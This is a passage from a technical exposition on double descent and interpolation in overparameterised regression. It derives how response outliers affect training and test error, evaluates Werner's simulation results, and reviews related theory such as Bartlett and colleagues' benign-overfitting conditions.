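Coordinate descent can reach an exact fit that is not the minimum-norm one, because each step moves along a single axis that usually lies partly outside the row space. Gradient descent from zero stays in the row space under both the Huber and squared losses, so the only interpolator it can converge to is the minimum-norm one.

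The two-point example shows the difference. The feature vectors are (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), both responses are 3, and the minimum-norm interpolator is (1, 1, 2). Coordinate descent with a limit of 1 per sweep goes as follows:

- In the first sweep, each coefficient rises by the full 1. The coefficients are (1, 1, 1), and both residuals are 1.
- In the second sweep, raising the first coefficient to 2 removes the first residual, and raising the second coefficient to 2 removes the second. The third coefficient stays at 1.

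The result is (2, 2, 1), which fits both points exactly but has a squared length of 9 instead of 6. If someone records the first response as 12, the same procedure takes seven sweeps and ends at (6.5, −2.5, 5.5), while the minimum-norm interpolator is (7, −2, 5). The large residual shrinks by 2 in most sweeps, so a recorded value of 12,000 would take about 6,000 sweeps.

Every exact fit has zero loss under both the Huber and squared-error criteria. The algorithm's starting point and the directions in which it moves determine which exact fit it reaches, so two methods can both have zero training error and still predict differently at new points. Werner suggests that the Huber fit coincides with the minimum-norm interpolator once the residuals are small, but this does not follow from the reason given, that the Huber loss is then quadratic.

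### Why Tukey fits stall

The Tukey loss is also zero only when r = 0, so its global minimisers at p ≥ n are the interpolators, but it has many other stationary points. As with the Huber loss, the gradient vanishes only if the derivative is zero at every training point. The Tukey derivative is zero at r = 0 and wherever |r| ≥ k, so at any stationary point with p ≥ n, the model either fits each training point exactly or misses it by at least k = 4.685.

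When a point's residual is beyond k, a small change in the coefficients does not affect its loss, so the point contributes nothing to the gradient. Werner gives this flatness as the reason the training error does not vanish. An outlier of 100 is far beyond k, but many clean points may be beyond it too. If the algorithm starts with all coefficients at zero, the initial residuals equal the responses. With normal coefficients, the clean responses have a standard deviation of about 4.9 at an SNR of 5 and about 14.8 at an SNR of 0.1. About a third of them exceed 4.685 in absolute value in the first case and about three quarters in the second. Adding features does not make these points contribute to the gradient, which fits the nearly constant training errors that Werner found even for clean data.

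Training error can even rise when features are contaminated. The coefficients change to fit the points that still influence them, and a contaminated cell multiplies any change in its coefficient by about 100. If the affected point's residual already exceeds k, it can grow without adding to the loss. The number of contaminated cells per row grows with p, which may explain why the training error rises with p at q = 0.25 and 0.5.

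### Why trimmed fits leave points out

Least trimmed squares fits h of the n points and discards the rest. Programs usually compute it by fitting a subset of h points, selecting the h points with the smallest residuals, and repeating. This procedure fails when p ≥ h because any h points then have an exact fit. The first fit has zero residuals on its subset, so the next selection returns the same points, and the starting subset determines the answer even if it contains outliers. Werner chose SLTS and RRBoost to avoid this problem. The penalty in SLTS prevents an exact fit even to the points it keeps.

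The interpolator on the SLTS subset fits its 25 points exactly from p = 25, half the usual threshold. The other 25 points count towards the training error, but they act as test points because the interpolator isn't fitted to them. Their errors should therefore peak near p = 25, the interpolation threshold of the smaller fit. Werner's grid has no model size between 20 and 30, but at q = 0.5 with contaminated responses, the training error peaks slightly at p = 20 and then falls considerably.

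When p is very large and the features are independent, the predictions for the discarded points are close to zero, so their residuals are nearly equal to their responses. Take the running example, in which five of 50 responses are 100 too high and clean responses have a variance of 24. If the method discards all five outliers and 20 clean points, its training error approaches

(5 × 10,024 + 20 × 24)/50 ≈ 1,012.

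Almost all of this training error comes from the five outliers. A successful trimmed fit must have a large training error on contaminated data, because it leaves the gross errors unfitted. That large error does not by itself show whether the trimmed fit predicts better than an exact fit.

### Early stopping and ridge penalties

Least squares itself can miss zero if the analyst stops the optimisation early or adds a penalty. After t steps of gradient descent from zero with step size η, the residual vector is

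(I − ηK)ᵗy,

where the superscript t is a power. Each step multiplies the part of y along an eigenvector of K by 1 − ηλᵢ, where λᵢ is the eigenvalue. Parts with large eigenvalues disappear quickly, and the part with the smallest eigenvalue takes the longest. If that part starts with size A, the number of steps needed to bring it below a tolerance τ is

t = ln(A/τ) / −ln(1 − ηλ_min).

The table gives this number for n = 50 and τ = 0.01. It uses the large-sample values (√p − √n)² and (√p + √n)² for the smallest and largest eigenvalues, and η is one over the largest eigenvalue. The starting size A is the square root of the mean squared response. It is about 4.9 for clean data at an SNR of 5, 32 when a tenth of the responses have outliers of 100, and 3,162 when those outliers are 10,000.

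| Features p | Clean data | Outliers of 100 | Outliers of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 208 steps | 271 steps | 424 steps |
| 200 | 53 steps | 69 steps | 108 steps |
| 5,000 | 6 steps | 8 steps | 12 steps |

With a limit of 100 steps, the fit at p = 200 would meet the tolerance for clean data and for outliers of 100, but not for outliers of 10,000. The apparent threshold would then depend on the contamination, even though exact fits exist from p = 50 in every case. The number of steps grows only logarithmically with outlier size, so at p = 100, making the outliers ten times larger adds about 77 steps. Under the Huber loss, which limits each residual's effect on the gradient, the number of steps grows in proportion to the outlier's size.

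Features with a nonzero mean slow gradient descent because they give K one very large eigenvalue. For a mean of 5 and n = 50, that eigenvalue is about 1,250p, while the others are close to p when p is large. If the step size is small enough for the largest eigenvalue, each step removes less than 0.1% of the residual along the other eigenvectors, and about 92% of it remains after 100 steps. Coordinate descent has a related problem because the columns of X are then nearly parallel.

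Early stopping can help if the true signal lies mainly along the fast directions and the noise along the slow ones. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) derives exact learning curves for gradient training of a kernel model, from initialisation to interpolation. Each training label either follows a shared linear rule or is unrelated to the input. The curves depend on how strong the part of the kernel aligned with the rule is compared with the higher-order parts, which let the model fit the unpredictable labels.

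Ridge regression never reaches zero training error unless y is zero. For the penalty λ defined earlier, its residual vector is

nλ(K + nλI)⁻¹y.

Ridge regression with λ > 0 leaves a positive fraction, nλ/(λᵢ + nλ), of the part of y along each eigenvector of XXᵀ. Adding features increases the eigenvalues λᵢ and shrinks the residuals, but no finite p removes them. With n = 50, λ = 1 and p = 5,000, about 1% of each response remains. The training error is then about 0.002 for clean data, 0.1 with outliers of 100 and 980 with outliers of 10,000. Reducing the residual below 0.01 would take about 500,000 features for an outlier of 100 and about 50 million for an outlier of 10,000.

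### Classification: when can a line separate the labels?

In linear classification, each label is +1 or −1, and a prediction is correct if xᵀb has the right sign. The training error is the share of predictions with the wrong sign. It can reach zero if and only if the data are linearly separable, meaning that some hyperplane separates the positive points from the negative ones. If X has rank n, every labelling is separable, because a regression could fit the values +1 and −1 exactly. When p < n, separability depends on the labels.

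Suppose that the labels follow a linear rule without noise. They are then separable as soon as the fit includes all the relevant features, which would be p = 20 in a classification version of Werner's design. Now suppose that every label is the result of a coin flip. Thomas Cover's counting formula from 1965 gives the probability that a hyperplane through the origin separates n points in general position:

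2¹⁻ⁿ × [C(n − 1, 0) + C(n − 1, 1) + … + C(n − 1, p − 1)],

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For n = 50, this probability is about 8% at p = 20, exactly 50% at p = 25 and about 92% at p = 30. The typical threshold for random labels is therefore p = n/2.

In regression, a single noisy response moves the threshold from s to n. In classification, noise can move it gradually, because one wrong label close to the boundary may leave the data separable, while many wrong labels usually do not.

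### Quadratic networks: a threshold with the noise level in it

*High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks* (Martin, Biroli and Bach, 2026) derives a threshold that depends explicitly on the noise. The trained "student" network has one hidden layer, whose units square their inputs. A "teacher" network of the same kind generates the labels from d-dimensional Gaussian inputs, and Gaussian noise of variance Δ is added to the labels. The student has κ hidden units per input dimension, the teacher has κ*, and there are αd² training points.

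Although the network is nonlinear in its weights W, its output is linear in the matrix Z = WWᵀ. The problem therefore resembles linear regression on the entries of Z, except that Z can't have negative eigenvalues. If the student has fewer hidden units than inputs, the rank of Z is also limited.

When the labels are noisy and the student has at least enough units to represent the teacher, Martin and colleagues find that the training loss can reach zero if and only if α ≤ α_inter. This is in the limit of a vanishing ridge-type penalty. Two equations determine a cut-off ω and a noise strength ξ:

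min(κ, 1) = ∫ dμ_ξ(x), over x ≥ ω,

2ξ·α_inter = ∫ x² dμ_ξ(x) − Δ/2 − Q*, over x ≥ max(0, ω).

Here μ_ξ is the distribution of the eigenvalues of the teacher's matrix after adding a random symmetric matrix of variance ξ, and Q* is the mean squared eigenvalue of the teacher's matrix alone. The threshold itself is

α_inter = ∫ x h_ξ(x) dμ_ξ(x), over x ≥ max(0, ω),

where h_ξ is the Hilbert transform of μ_ξ, a standard integral transform in random matrix theory. The label noise Δ appears in the second equation, so changing it changes ξ and with it the threshold.

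The effect is easier to see at the two extremes. Without noise, an exact fit exists for any number of training points, because the teacher itself provides one. In that case α_inter marks the point beyond which the solution is unique. For κ* < 1 and κ ≥ (1 + κ*)/2, it has the value

α_inter = ½(½ + κ* − κ*²/2).

If κ* = 0.3, the threshold is about 0.378 in the limit of very weak noise. *The Nuclear Route* (2025) shows that the threshold approaches 1/4 as the noise becomes very large. Under very large noise, a network with 100 inputs and at least 100 hidden units could fit about 2,500 noisy labels exactly, compared with about 3,775 in the weak-noise limit.

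The ban on negative eigenvalues explains the dependence on noise. A symmetric d-by-d matrix has about d²/2 distinct entries, so without the ban it could fit any labels for up to d²/2 training points. Linear regression can likewise fit any labels for up to p points. When the labels are pure noise, the ban halves the matrix's limit to d²/4.

Martin and colleagues' formula relies on simplifying assumptions about the long-run behaviour of training, and they leave the rigorous justification of these assumptions to later work. Their simulations agree closely with the formula. In one set of runs with κ = 0.7, κ* = 0.5, Δ = 0.5 and no penalty, gradient descent fitted all the noisy labels below the predicted threshold and left a positive loss above it.

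### Trees and deeper networks

In 2019, Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues proposed a general way to describe such thresholds. They defined the effective model complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of training points on which it achieves, on average, approximately zero training error. Cheng and Spiegel (2026) recount in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* that Nakkiran and colleagues observed a peak in test error when this number roughly equals the sample size. The effective complexity depends on the whole procedure, including its penalty and number of steps, and on the training data. For the minimum-norm interpolator with continuous features and noisy responses, it is p. For a Huber fit limited to 100 iterations, it can be much lower and depends on the outliers.

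The labels can strongly affect how large a decision tree must be to reach zero training error. Cheng and Spiegel trained single trees on 10,000 images of handwritten digits and increased the maximum number of leaves, the end groups into which a tree sorts its inputs. With the correct labels, about 2,000 leaves were enough to fit the training data, because many images of the same digit can share a leaf. With entirely random labels, the trees needed 10,000 leaves, one for each image. Cheng and Spiegel counted a training loss below 10⁻⁴ as zero, so these thresholds also depend on that tolerance.

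Neural networks can fit wrong labels too. Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*, found that label noise raises the peak in test error for networks trained on images. The width at which the fit becomes exact, called the interpolation threshold, depends partly on weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the weights during training. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained two-layer networks to add numbers modulo 113, with some training answers replaced by random wrong ones. They varied the weight decay and the number of hidden units, which ranged from 17 to 4,097. Stronger weight decay moved the threshold to wider networks.

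Weight decay resembles a ridge penalty, but in these experiments it only delays zero training error. The network can still reach zero because performance is measured by accuracy, which requires the correct answer to have the highest score but not to match a numerical target exactly.

Liu and Lu also found that the networks fitted the wrong answers slightly earlier in training than the correct ones. This conflicts with the usual argument for early stopping, which relies on networks learning typical examples first.

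Some networks cannot fit all the noisy labels at any width. Liu and Lu give the example of a network that uses the same first-layer weights for both numbers in a sum, so it must give the same answer to 3 + 5 as to 5 + 3. If random errors give those two sums different answers in the training data, the network cannot fit both, just as a linear regression cannot fit two different responses for the same feature vector.

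## How much do outliers in the responses harm predictions?

If the features are independent, centred Gaussians and the outliers don't depend on them, outliers in the responses raise the minimum-norm interpolator's average test error exactly as much as ordinary noise with the same mean square would. This increase is largest near p = n and shrinks as the model gains features, but the fit also recovers less of the true signal. In Werner's simulation, the outliers are so large that predicting zero everywhere would have a lower expected error than the interpolator at every model size.

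### Signal loss and corruption error

Let e = ε + a again stand for the noise and the outliers together. Since y = Xβ + e, the minimum-norm fit is

β̂ = X⁺Xβ + X⁺e.

The vector X⁺Xβ is the part of the true coefficients that the fit recovers, and X⁺e is the part that reproduces the errors. Subtracting β gives

β̂ − β = X⁺e − (I − X⁺X)β.

At a new point x, the prediction differs from the true signal by xᵀ(β̂ − β). The excess test error is the mean square of this difference. If the features are independent with mean zero and variance one, it equals ‖β̂ − β‖², the squared distance between the estimated and true coefficients.

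When p > n, the matrix X⁺X projects onto the row space of X. The missing signal (I − X⁺X)β lies in the null space and X⁺e lies in the row space, so they are perpendicular, and by Pythagoras

excess test error = ‖(I − X⁺X)β‖² + ‖X⁺e‖².

The term with β is the signal loss, and the term with e is the corruption error.

In the two-point example, the clean fit differs from the true coefficients by (1, 1, −1), a signal loss of 3. The outlier adds (6, −3, 3), a corruption error of 54, so the squared distance from the contaminated fit to the true coefficients is 57.

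### The test error when p > n

*Two models of double descent for weak features* (Belkin, Hsu and Xu, 2019) used this split to derive an exact formula when the features are Gaussian and the noise is ordinary. The same steps work with outliers.

The row space is an n-dimensional subspace of the p-dimensional feature space. With independent standard Gaussian features, every orientation of it is equally likely, so the expected share of β's squared length that lies in it doesn't depend on β's direction. The shares for p perpendicular directions add up to n, so each expected share is n/p. The expected signal loss is therefore ‖β‖²(1 − n/p).

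For the corruption error, start with a single outlier of size c at the first training point and no other errors. Then X⁺e is the shortest coefficient vector that predicts c at that point and zero at all the others. To predict zero at the others, it must be perpendicular to their feature vectors. Let d be the part of x₁ that is perpendicular to the other n − 1 feature vectors. The shortest solution is

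X⁺e = (c/‖d‖²)d,

and its squared length is c²/‖d‖². The vector d has p − n + 1 independent standard normal components, so ‖d‖² has a chi-square distribution with p − n + 1 degrees of freedom. The mean of 1/‖d‖² is 1/(p − n − 1) for p ≥ n + 2 and infinite for p = n and p = n + 1. On average, then, the outlier adds c²/(p − n − 1) to the test error.

Every other error vector reduces to this case. Rotating the response space does not change the distribution of X, and a suitable rotation turns e into a vector whose only nonzero entry is ‖e‖. The corruption error is therefore ‖e‖² divided by the same chi-square variable. The average of ‖e‖² is n(σ² + qc²), or n times the effective noise variance, so for p > n + 1

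expected excess test error = ‖β‖²(1 − n/p) + (σ² + qc²) · n/(p − n − 1).

Kunitomo and Mochizuki (2026), in *Over-parametrization and Double Decent Phenomena*, prove the large-sample version for ordinary noise with similarly elementary tools.

This is an average over training sets, and a single training set can produce a much larger error when p is close to n. *High-Dimensional Interpolators Can Be Fragile* (2026) shows that the test error of ridgeless regression has a polynomial right tail, so extreme errors are rare but not exponentially rare. For Gaussian features, the chi-square variable implies that the probability of a corruption error above t falls like t^(−(p − n + 1)/2). With 50 training points, the exponent is −1.5 at p = 52, which makes the variance of the corruption error infinite, and −5.5 at p = 60. At p = 5,000, the corruption error varies by only a few per cent between training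 sets.

### The test error when p < n − 1

If the fit includes all s relevant features and p < n, then X⁺X is the identity matrix and the signal loss is zero. Only the corruption error ‖X⁺e‖² remains. By the rotation argument again, its average depends on e only through ‖e‖² and equals ‖e‖²/n times the average trace of (XᵀX)⁻¹. Each of the p diagonal entries of that matrix averages 1/(n − p − 1), for the same reason as before but with columns of X in place of rows. Hence, for s ≤ p < n − 1,

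expected excess test error = (σ² + qc²) · p/(n − p − 1).

Belkin and colleagues credit the version with ordinary noise to Breiman and Freedman, who published it in 1983.

When p < s, the omitted features act as further noise in the training data, as they did for the training error, and the fit also cannot predict their contribution at new points. If ω is the sum of the squared omitted coefficients, the expected excess test error is

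ω + (ω + σ² + qc²) · p/(n − p − 1).

### Why outliers count as extra noise

Both formulas depend on the outliers only through qc². Five outliers of 100 therefore harm predictions as much on average as one outlier of about 224, or as Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 32 on all 50 responses. It also doesn't matter that Werner's outliers all have the same sign. Because the features are centred and independent, the coefficient changes that fit different outliers are perpendicular on average, so the outliers do not reinforce each other.

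Lee and Lee (2023), in *Prediction Risk and Estimation Risk of the Ridgeless Least Squares Estimator*, prove a more general result that allows errors to be correlated or have unequal variances. If the errors are independent of X and rotating the response space leaves the distribution of X unchanged, their expected contribution to the test error depends only on the trace of their covariance matrix, which is the sum of their variances. The theorem assumes errors with mean zero, whereas Werner's outliers shift the average response by qc, but the proof still works if the matrix of mean products, E[eeᵀ], replaces the covariance matrix.

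They also tested real, non-Gaussian features. The targets were average log wages in 1,415 groups from American census data, defined by age, type of degree and field of degree, and the predictors were 209 to 2,182 features built from category indicators. They then added artificial noise to the training data, keeping its total variance fixed but varying how strongly it was correlated within clusters. The test errors were almost identical across these correlation levels, especially for p > n.

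The equivalence breaks down if the corruption depends on the features, and the argument about signs fails if the features are not centred.

### From 5 to 5,000 features

The table applies the formulas to the running example, with n = 50, s = 20, ‖β‖² = 20 and σ² = 4. A tenth of the responses have outliers of size c. The zero predictor has an excess test error of 20 in every row.

| Features p | Clean data | c = 100 | c = 10,000 |
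|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17.2 | 130.8 | 1.1 million |
| 10 | 13.6 | 270 | 2.6 million |
| 20 | 2.8 | 692 | 6.9 million |
| 40 | 17.8 | 4,462 | 44 million |
| 60 | 25.6 | 5,581 | 56 million |
| 100 | 14.1 | 1,034 | 10 million |
| 500 | 18.4 | 129.8 | 1.1 million |
| 5,000 | 19.8 | 29.9 | 101,000 |

With outliers of 100, for instance, the effective noise variance is 1,004, so the error at p = 20 is 1,004 × 20/29, or about 692. At p = 5,000, the signal loss is 20 × 0.99 = 19.8 and the corruption error is 1,004 × 50/4,949 ≈ 10.1, for a total error of about 29.9.

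The total error falls from 5,581 at p = 60 to 29.9 at p = 5,000 entirely because the corruption error drops from 5,578 to 10.1. Over the same range, the signal loss rises from 3.3 to 19.8.

When p is large, many small coefficients can together fit an outlier with little effect on predictions at new points. For a single outlier of 100 at p = 5,000, the coefficients that fit it have a Euclidean norm of about 1.4, so each is roughly 0.02 in size. At the corrupted training point, their products with the feature values add up to 100. A new point has unrelated feature values, so most of the products cancel and the typical error is only 1.4. At p = 60, the coefficients that fit the same outlier have a root-mean-square norm of 33, and the root-mean-square error at a new point is also 33.

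### The signal spreads out too

Muthukumar, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2019), in *Harmless interpolation of noisy data in regression*, explain the spreading with an example from signal processing. The features are waves of increasing frequency, and the n training points are evenly spaced. At those points, a wave that completes k cycles is indistinguishable from its aliases, the waves that complete k + n cycles, k + 2n cycles and so on. With p features, each wave belongs to a group of p/n aliases, and the minimum-norm fit divides any coefficient equally among them.

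With 50 points and 5,000 waves, a coefficient of 1 becomes 100 coefficients of 0.01, which reduces the squared length from 1 to 0.01. If the coefficient came from noise, this is a 100-fold improvement. If it came from the signal, the true wave keeps only 1% of its coefficient, and the other 99% goes to waves that match it at the training points but differ elsewhere. Muthukumar and colleagues call this "signal bleed".

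Independent Gaussian features have no exact aliases, but on average each relevant feature still keeps a share n/p of its true coefficient. In one of their simulations with such features, 500 features were relevant and there were 5,000 training points. As they added irrelevant features, the test error converged to the error from always predicting zero.

The formula for p > n makes the competition between signal and corruption explicit when rearranged as

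‖β‖² + (n/p) · [(σ² + qc²) · p/(p − n − 1) − ‖β‖²].

The first ‖β‖² is the error of the zero predictor. The bracket compares the corruption the fit takes in with the signal it recovers, and the factor n/p scales both. When p is much larger than n, adding features brings the whole expression closer to ‖β‖² but hardly affects the sign of the bracket.

### When is the fit better than predicting zero?

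The fit has a lower expected error than the zero predictor if the bracket is negative, which means

‖β‖²/(σ² + qc²) > p/(p − n − 1).

The left-hand side is an effective SNR that counts the outliers as noise. The right-hand side is 52 at p = 52, about 2 at p = 100 and 1.01 at p = 5,000. It exceeds 1 for every p > n + 1, so the interpolator cannot improve on the zero predictor at any of these p if the effective SNR is 1 or less.

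Hastie and colleagues found the same dividing line for clean data in the large-sample limit. If the SNR is at most 1, the test error beyond the threshold falls steadily towards the zero predictor's error but stays above it. If the SNR is greater than 1, the test error drops below the zero predictor's once p/n exceeds SNR/(SNR − 1), reaches a minimum at p/n = √SNR/(√SNR − 1), and then rises towards the zero predictor's error from below. In the clean example, with an SNR of 5 and 50 points, the exact formula gives a crossing at p = 64 and a minimum of about 14.0 near p = 92.

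With five outliers of size 100, the effective SNR is 20/1,004, or about 0.02, and the interpolator never does better than the zero predictor. The same would be true with only one such outlier, since the effective SNR would still be only 20/204. The fit at p = 5,000 would have a lower expected error than the zero predictor only if the five outliers were each smaller than about 12.6, or if a single outlier were smaller than about 28.

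Outliers of size 10,000 reduce the effective SNR to two millionths. The expected error at p = 5,000 is then about 5,000 times that of the zero predictor. Reducing the corruption error to 1 would take about 500 million features, compared with about 50,000 for outliers of size 100. A fit with 500 million features would lose practically all of the signal.

Some of this damage is due to exact fitting and the rest to choosing the shortest coefficients. We can separate the two using a theorem of Muthukumar and colleagues, which gives the lowest test error that any interpolator can have. Every exact fit b satisfies X(b − β) = e, and the shortest vector b − β with this property is X⁺e. With independent unit-variance features, the lowest test error is therefore the corruption error. At p = 5,000 with outliers of 100, this is 10.1, half the error of the zero predictor. An exact fit could therefore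 fit these outliers and still predict usefully, but finding the best one, β + X⁺e, requires knowing β. The minimum-norm interpolator has the same corruption error but also loses 99% of the signal's variance. With outliers of 10,000, the lowest test error is about 101,000, so every exact fit to these features is useless on average.

For sparse signals, Muthukumar and colleagues propose a two-step compromise. It first estimates the signal with a method suited to few relevant features, then fits what remains with the shortest possible coefficient vector. They analyse it for Gaussian noise. With gross outliers, it would work only if the first step could still find the signal.

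More training data does not help if the number of features p grows only in proportion to the number of training examples n. At a fixed ratio p/n, the corruption error approaches (σ² + qc²)/(p/n − 1) as n increases. Muthukumar and colleagues therefore conclude that noise becomes harmless only if p grows faster than n.

### Why the first descent disappears

In the clean example, the error falls from 17.2 at p = 5 to 2.8 at p = 20 during the first descent, because each new feature captures part of the missing signal. With outliers of 100, the error rises from 130.8 to 692 over the same range. Going from 5 to 10 features, for example, recovers signal with a variance of 5 on average but increases the error from fitting noise, outliers and omitted signal by about 144.

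The condition for a first descent has a simple form. Write v for the effective noise variance σ² + qc², and suppose that the fit uses a random selection of p ≤ s relevant features. The expected excess test error plus v is then

[‖β‖²(1 − p/s) + v] · (n − 1)/(n − p − 1).

Both the bracket and the denominator shrink linearly with p. The error falls all the way to p = s if the bracket shrinks proportionally faster, which happens when

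‖β‖²/v > s/(n − s − 1),

and rises all the way if the inequality is reversed.

In Werner's basic scenarios the right-hand side is 20/29, or about 0.69. With clean data, Werner found the lowest error at p = 20 for SNRs of 2 and 5, which are above this threshold, while the error rose from the start for SNRs of 0.1 and 0.5, which are below it. With response contamination, the effective SNR is at most about 0.05 in any of these scenarios and, as the condition predicts, Werner found that the error increased up to p = n at every SNR. With 200 training points the threshold falls to 0.11, which is still above the effective SNR, and Werner again found no minimum at p = 20.

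When its D relevant features outnumber the training points, the model of Belkin and colleagues has no first descent, even with clean data. They select p of these features at random, and below the threshold each new feature recovers too little signal to offset the variance it adds. Beyond the threshold, however, new features continue to add signal, and the error is lowest with all D of them if the SNR exceeds D/(D − n − 1). This is the zero-predictor condition with p = D, because the best choice below the threshold is to use no features. In Werner's design, the fit already includes every relevant feature at p = 20, so features beyond the threshold can only dilute the signal.

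The order of the features also matters. Belkin and colleagues show an example in which adding the most important features first puts the lowest error at some p ≤ n. They also find the peak in error at p = n in a noise-free model with wave-shaped features, and *Double Descent for Random Fourier Series Models* (2026) extends the analysis to noisy data.

### Werner's test errors

For independent, centred features and contaminated responses, Werner reports that the test error rises until p = n and then falls steadily. A larger fraction of outliers raises the error when p < n and makes the later fall steeper. These results agree with the formulas, in which the corruption error is proportional to the effective noise variance.

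The SNR does not affect the shape because Werner sets it before adding the outliers. With normal coefficients and q = 0.1, a nominal SNR of 5 corresponds to an effective SNR of about 0.020, and a nominal SNR of 0.1 to about 0.017. Werner does not say whether the nominal SNR is a ratio of variances or of standard deviations, but the effective SNR stays below 0.05 under either definition.

At p = 5,000, Werner describes the test error after training on contaminated responses as comparable to that after training on clean data. Werner's test error includes the noise in the test responses, so it equals the excess error plus σ². At an SNR of 5, the expected values are 23.8 for clean data and 33.9, 48.1 and 74.4 for q = 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5. The value for q = 0.5 is three times the clean value, but such differences are easy to miss on a plot tall enough to show the peak. At an SNR of 0.1, the values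 are close, 222 for clean data and 272 for q = 0.5, but only because the noise in the test responses contributes 200 to both.

The scale of the plots may also hide a rise in the clean curves. Werner describes them as nearly constant after the drop from the peak, but by the formula, total test error at an SNR of 5 rises from about 18.0 near p = 92 to 23.8 at p = 5,000.

With 200 training points, the error at the largest model size is higher than with 50, and Werner notes that the curves still seem to be falling. At q = 0.1 there are 20 outliers instead of five, and the largest model has 4,000 features instead of 5,000. Its expected excess error is about 72, and it would need about 20,000 features to match the corruption error of the 50-point design. With c = 10,000, the curves have the same shape but much larger values. At p = 4,000, the formula gives an excess error of about 526,000 for q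 = 0.1 and about 4.7 million for q = 0.9.

### Is this very good generalisation?

In the abstract, Werner attributes the interpolator's "very good generalization performance" at large p to double descent. Werner is more careful in the discussion, pointing out that contaminated responses produce no double descent because the error does not fall before the peak.

The interpolator performs well only compared with its own results with fewer features. In the running example, its excess error is 29.9 at p = 5,000, far below the 5,581 at p = 60 and the 130.8 at p = 5. But the zero predictor, which ignores the training data, has an error of 20, and least squares on the 20 relevant features would reach 2.8 with clean data. According to the formulas, the interpolator's expected error exceeds the zero predictor's at every p in all of Werner's scenarios with independent, centred features and contaminated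 responses.

Even with clean data, the interpolator at p = 5,000 has a test error of 19.8, hardly better than the 20 from predicting zero. Its predictions have a standard deviation of about 0.5, compared with 4.5 for the true signal, and a correlation with the signal of about 0.09. After training on the contaminated responses, the predictions' standard deviation is about 3.2 and their correlation with the signal is about 0.01. The two test errors are similar because neither fit recovers much of the signal and the 5,000 features spread the outliers' effect thinly.

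The falling curve is therefore weak evidence of robustness. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise warns against reading too much into a curve that approaches the zero predictor's error. A plot with a horizontal line at that error would have shown the contaminated curves falling towards the line from above.

Werner leaves extending double descent theory to contaminated data as future work. The existing theory already covers outliers that are independent of centred Gaussian features, if σ² is replaced by the effective noise variance.

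## What changes when features are correlated or not centred?

Correlated features vary more in some directions than in others. A few high-variance directions can carry the signal while many low-variance ones absorb the noise. Werner's correlated design has one high-variance direction, which nearly triples the harm from response outliers at p = 5,000. Features with a nonzero mean can do far more damage, because the fit then behaves as if it had an intercept, which absorbs the average outlier and adds it to every prediction.

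### Strong and weak directions

The covariance matrix Σ of the features has p perpendicular eigenvectors, and each eigenvalue is the variance of the features along its eigenvector. From here on, λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … denote these eigenvalues. For centred features the excess test error is

(β̂ − β)ᵀΣ(β̂ − β),

which adds up the squared coefficient errors along the eigenvectors, each multiplied by its eigenvalue. An error along a weak direction therefore costs little.

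Suppose that the 20 relevant features of the running example have variance 1 and that 4,000 irrelevant features have variance 0.001 each. The Gram matrix K is the sum of a part from the relevant features, X_S X_Sᵀ, and a part from the weak ones. The weak part is close to 4 times the identity matrix, because each point's weak features have a squared length of about 4,000 × 0.001 = 4 and those of different points are nearly perpendicular. The fitted coefficients of the relevant features are then approximately

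X_Sᵀ(X_S X_Sᵀ + 4I)⁻¹y,

which is the ridge regression formula with nλ = 4. The weak features supply the penalty, and they also fit whatever the ridge regression leaves over. Lecué and Shang (2023), in *A geometrical viewpoint on the benign overfitting property of the minimum ℓ₂-norm*, build their analysis on the same split into a ridge estimate and an overfitting component.

With clean data (n = 50, ‖β‖² = 20, σ² = 4), this interpolator has an expected excess error of about 2.3. Least squares on the 20 relevant features alone gives 2.8, and the interpolator with 5,000 independent features of equal variance gives 19.8. So an exact fit to noisy data can predict well if the features have the right covariance.

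### The theorem of Bartlett and colleagues

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out which covariances allow this. They use two measures of how many weak directions remain after the k strongest:

r_k = (λₖ₊₁ + λₖ₊₂ + …)/λₖ₊₁,

R_k = (λₖ₊₁ + λₖ₊₂ + …)²/(λₖ₊₁² + λₖ₊₂² + …).

Both are called effective ranks. If the remaining directions all have the same variance, both equal the number of those directions. If a few of them account for most of the variance, both are much smaller.

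The split index k* is the smallest k for which r_k ≥ bn, where b is a constant greater than 1. The k* directions before the split count as strong, and those after it are numerous and similar enough to act together as a ridge penalty. If k* is at least a certain constant fraction of n, the expected excess error is at least a constant times σ². Otherwise, the noise contributes an amount of order

σ²(k*/n + n/R_k*).

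The first part is the usual error from estimating k* coefficients from n points. The second is the error from fitting the remaining noise in the weak directions. Bartlett and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds of this form that differ only by constant factors, apart from a factor in the upper bound that depends on the required confidence level. Their upper bound on the signal's contribution to the error is ‖β‖²λ₁ times a quantity that vanishes when r₀/n does.

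Overfitting is benign if the excess error approaches zero as n grows although the fit reproduces all the noise. Bartlett and colleagues call a sequence of covariance matrices benign if

r₀/n → 0, k*/n → 0 and n/R_k* → 0.

The example with 20 strong features becomes such a sequence if the number of weak features grows like n² and their total variance like √n. Then r₀ is about 20 + √n, k* stays at 20 and R_k* is n², so all three ratios tend to zero.

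Overfitting is not benign when the eigenvalues fall like 1/k². The variances drop too fast for the weak directions to form a large group of similar size. The eigenvalues beyond k sum to about 1/k, so r_k is only slightly larger than k, and k* is about bn. Overfitting is not benign when the eigenvalues are equal either. With p independent features of variance one, k* = 0 and the noise term σ²n/p is small for large p, but r₀/n = p/n exceeds 1 and the fit loses the signal.

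### Putting outliers into the theorem

For a given feature matrix, the errors e = ε + a contribute eᵀCe to the excess risk, where C = K⁻¹XΣXᵀK⁻¹. For ordinary noise, this term averages σ² times the trace of C, which Bartlett and colleagues bound.

The same calculation covers response outliers if they are independent of the features and the features are Gaussian with mean zero. Replacing one point's feature vector xᵢ by −xᵢ then leaves the distribution of X unchanged but reverses the sign of every off-diagonal entry of C in row i and column i, so those entries average zero. The diagonal entries all have the same average because the points are interchangeable. Therefore only the mean square of the errors matters, and σ² + qc² can replace σ² for any covariance, even if all the outliers have the same sign. Reversing all the feature vectors at once shows that the cross term between errors and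 signal also averages zero.

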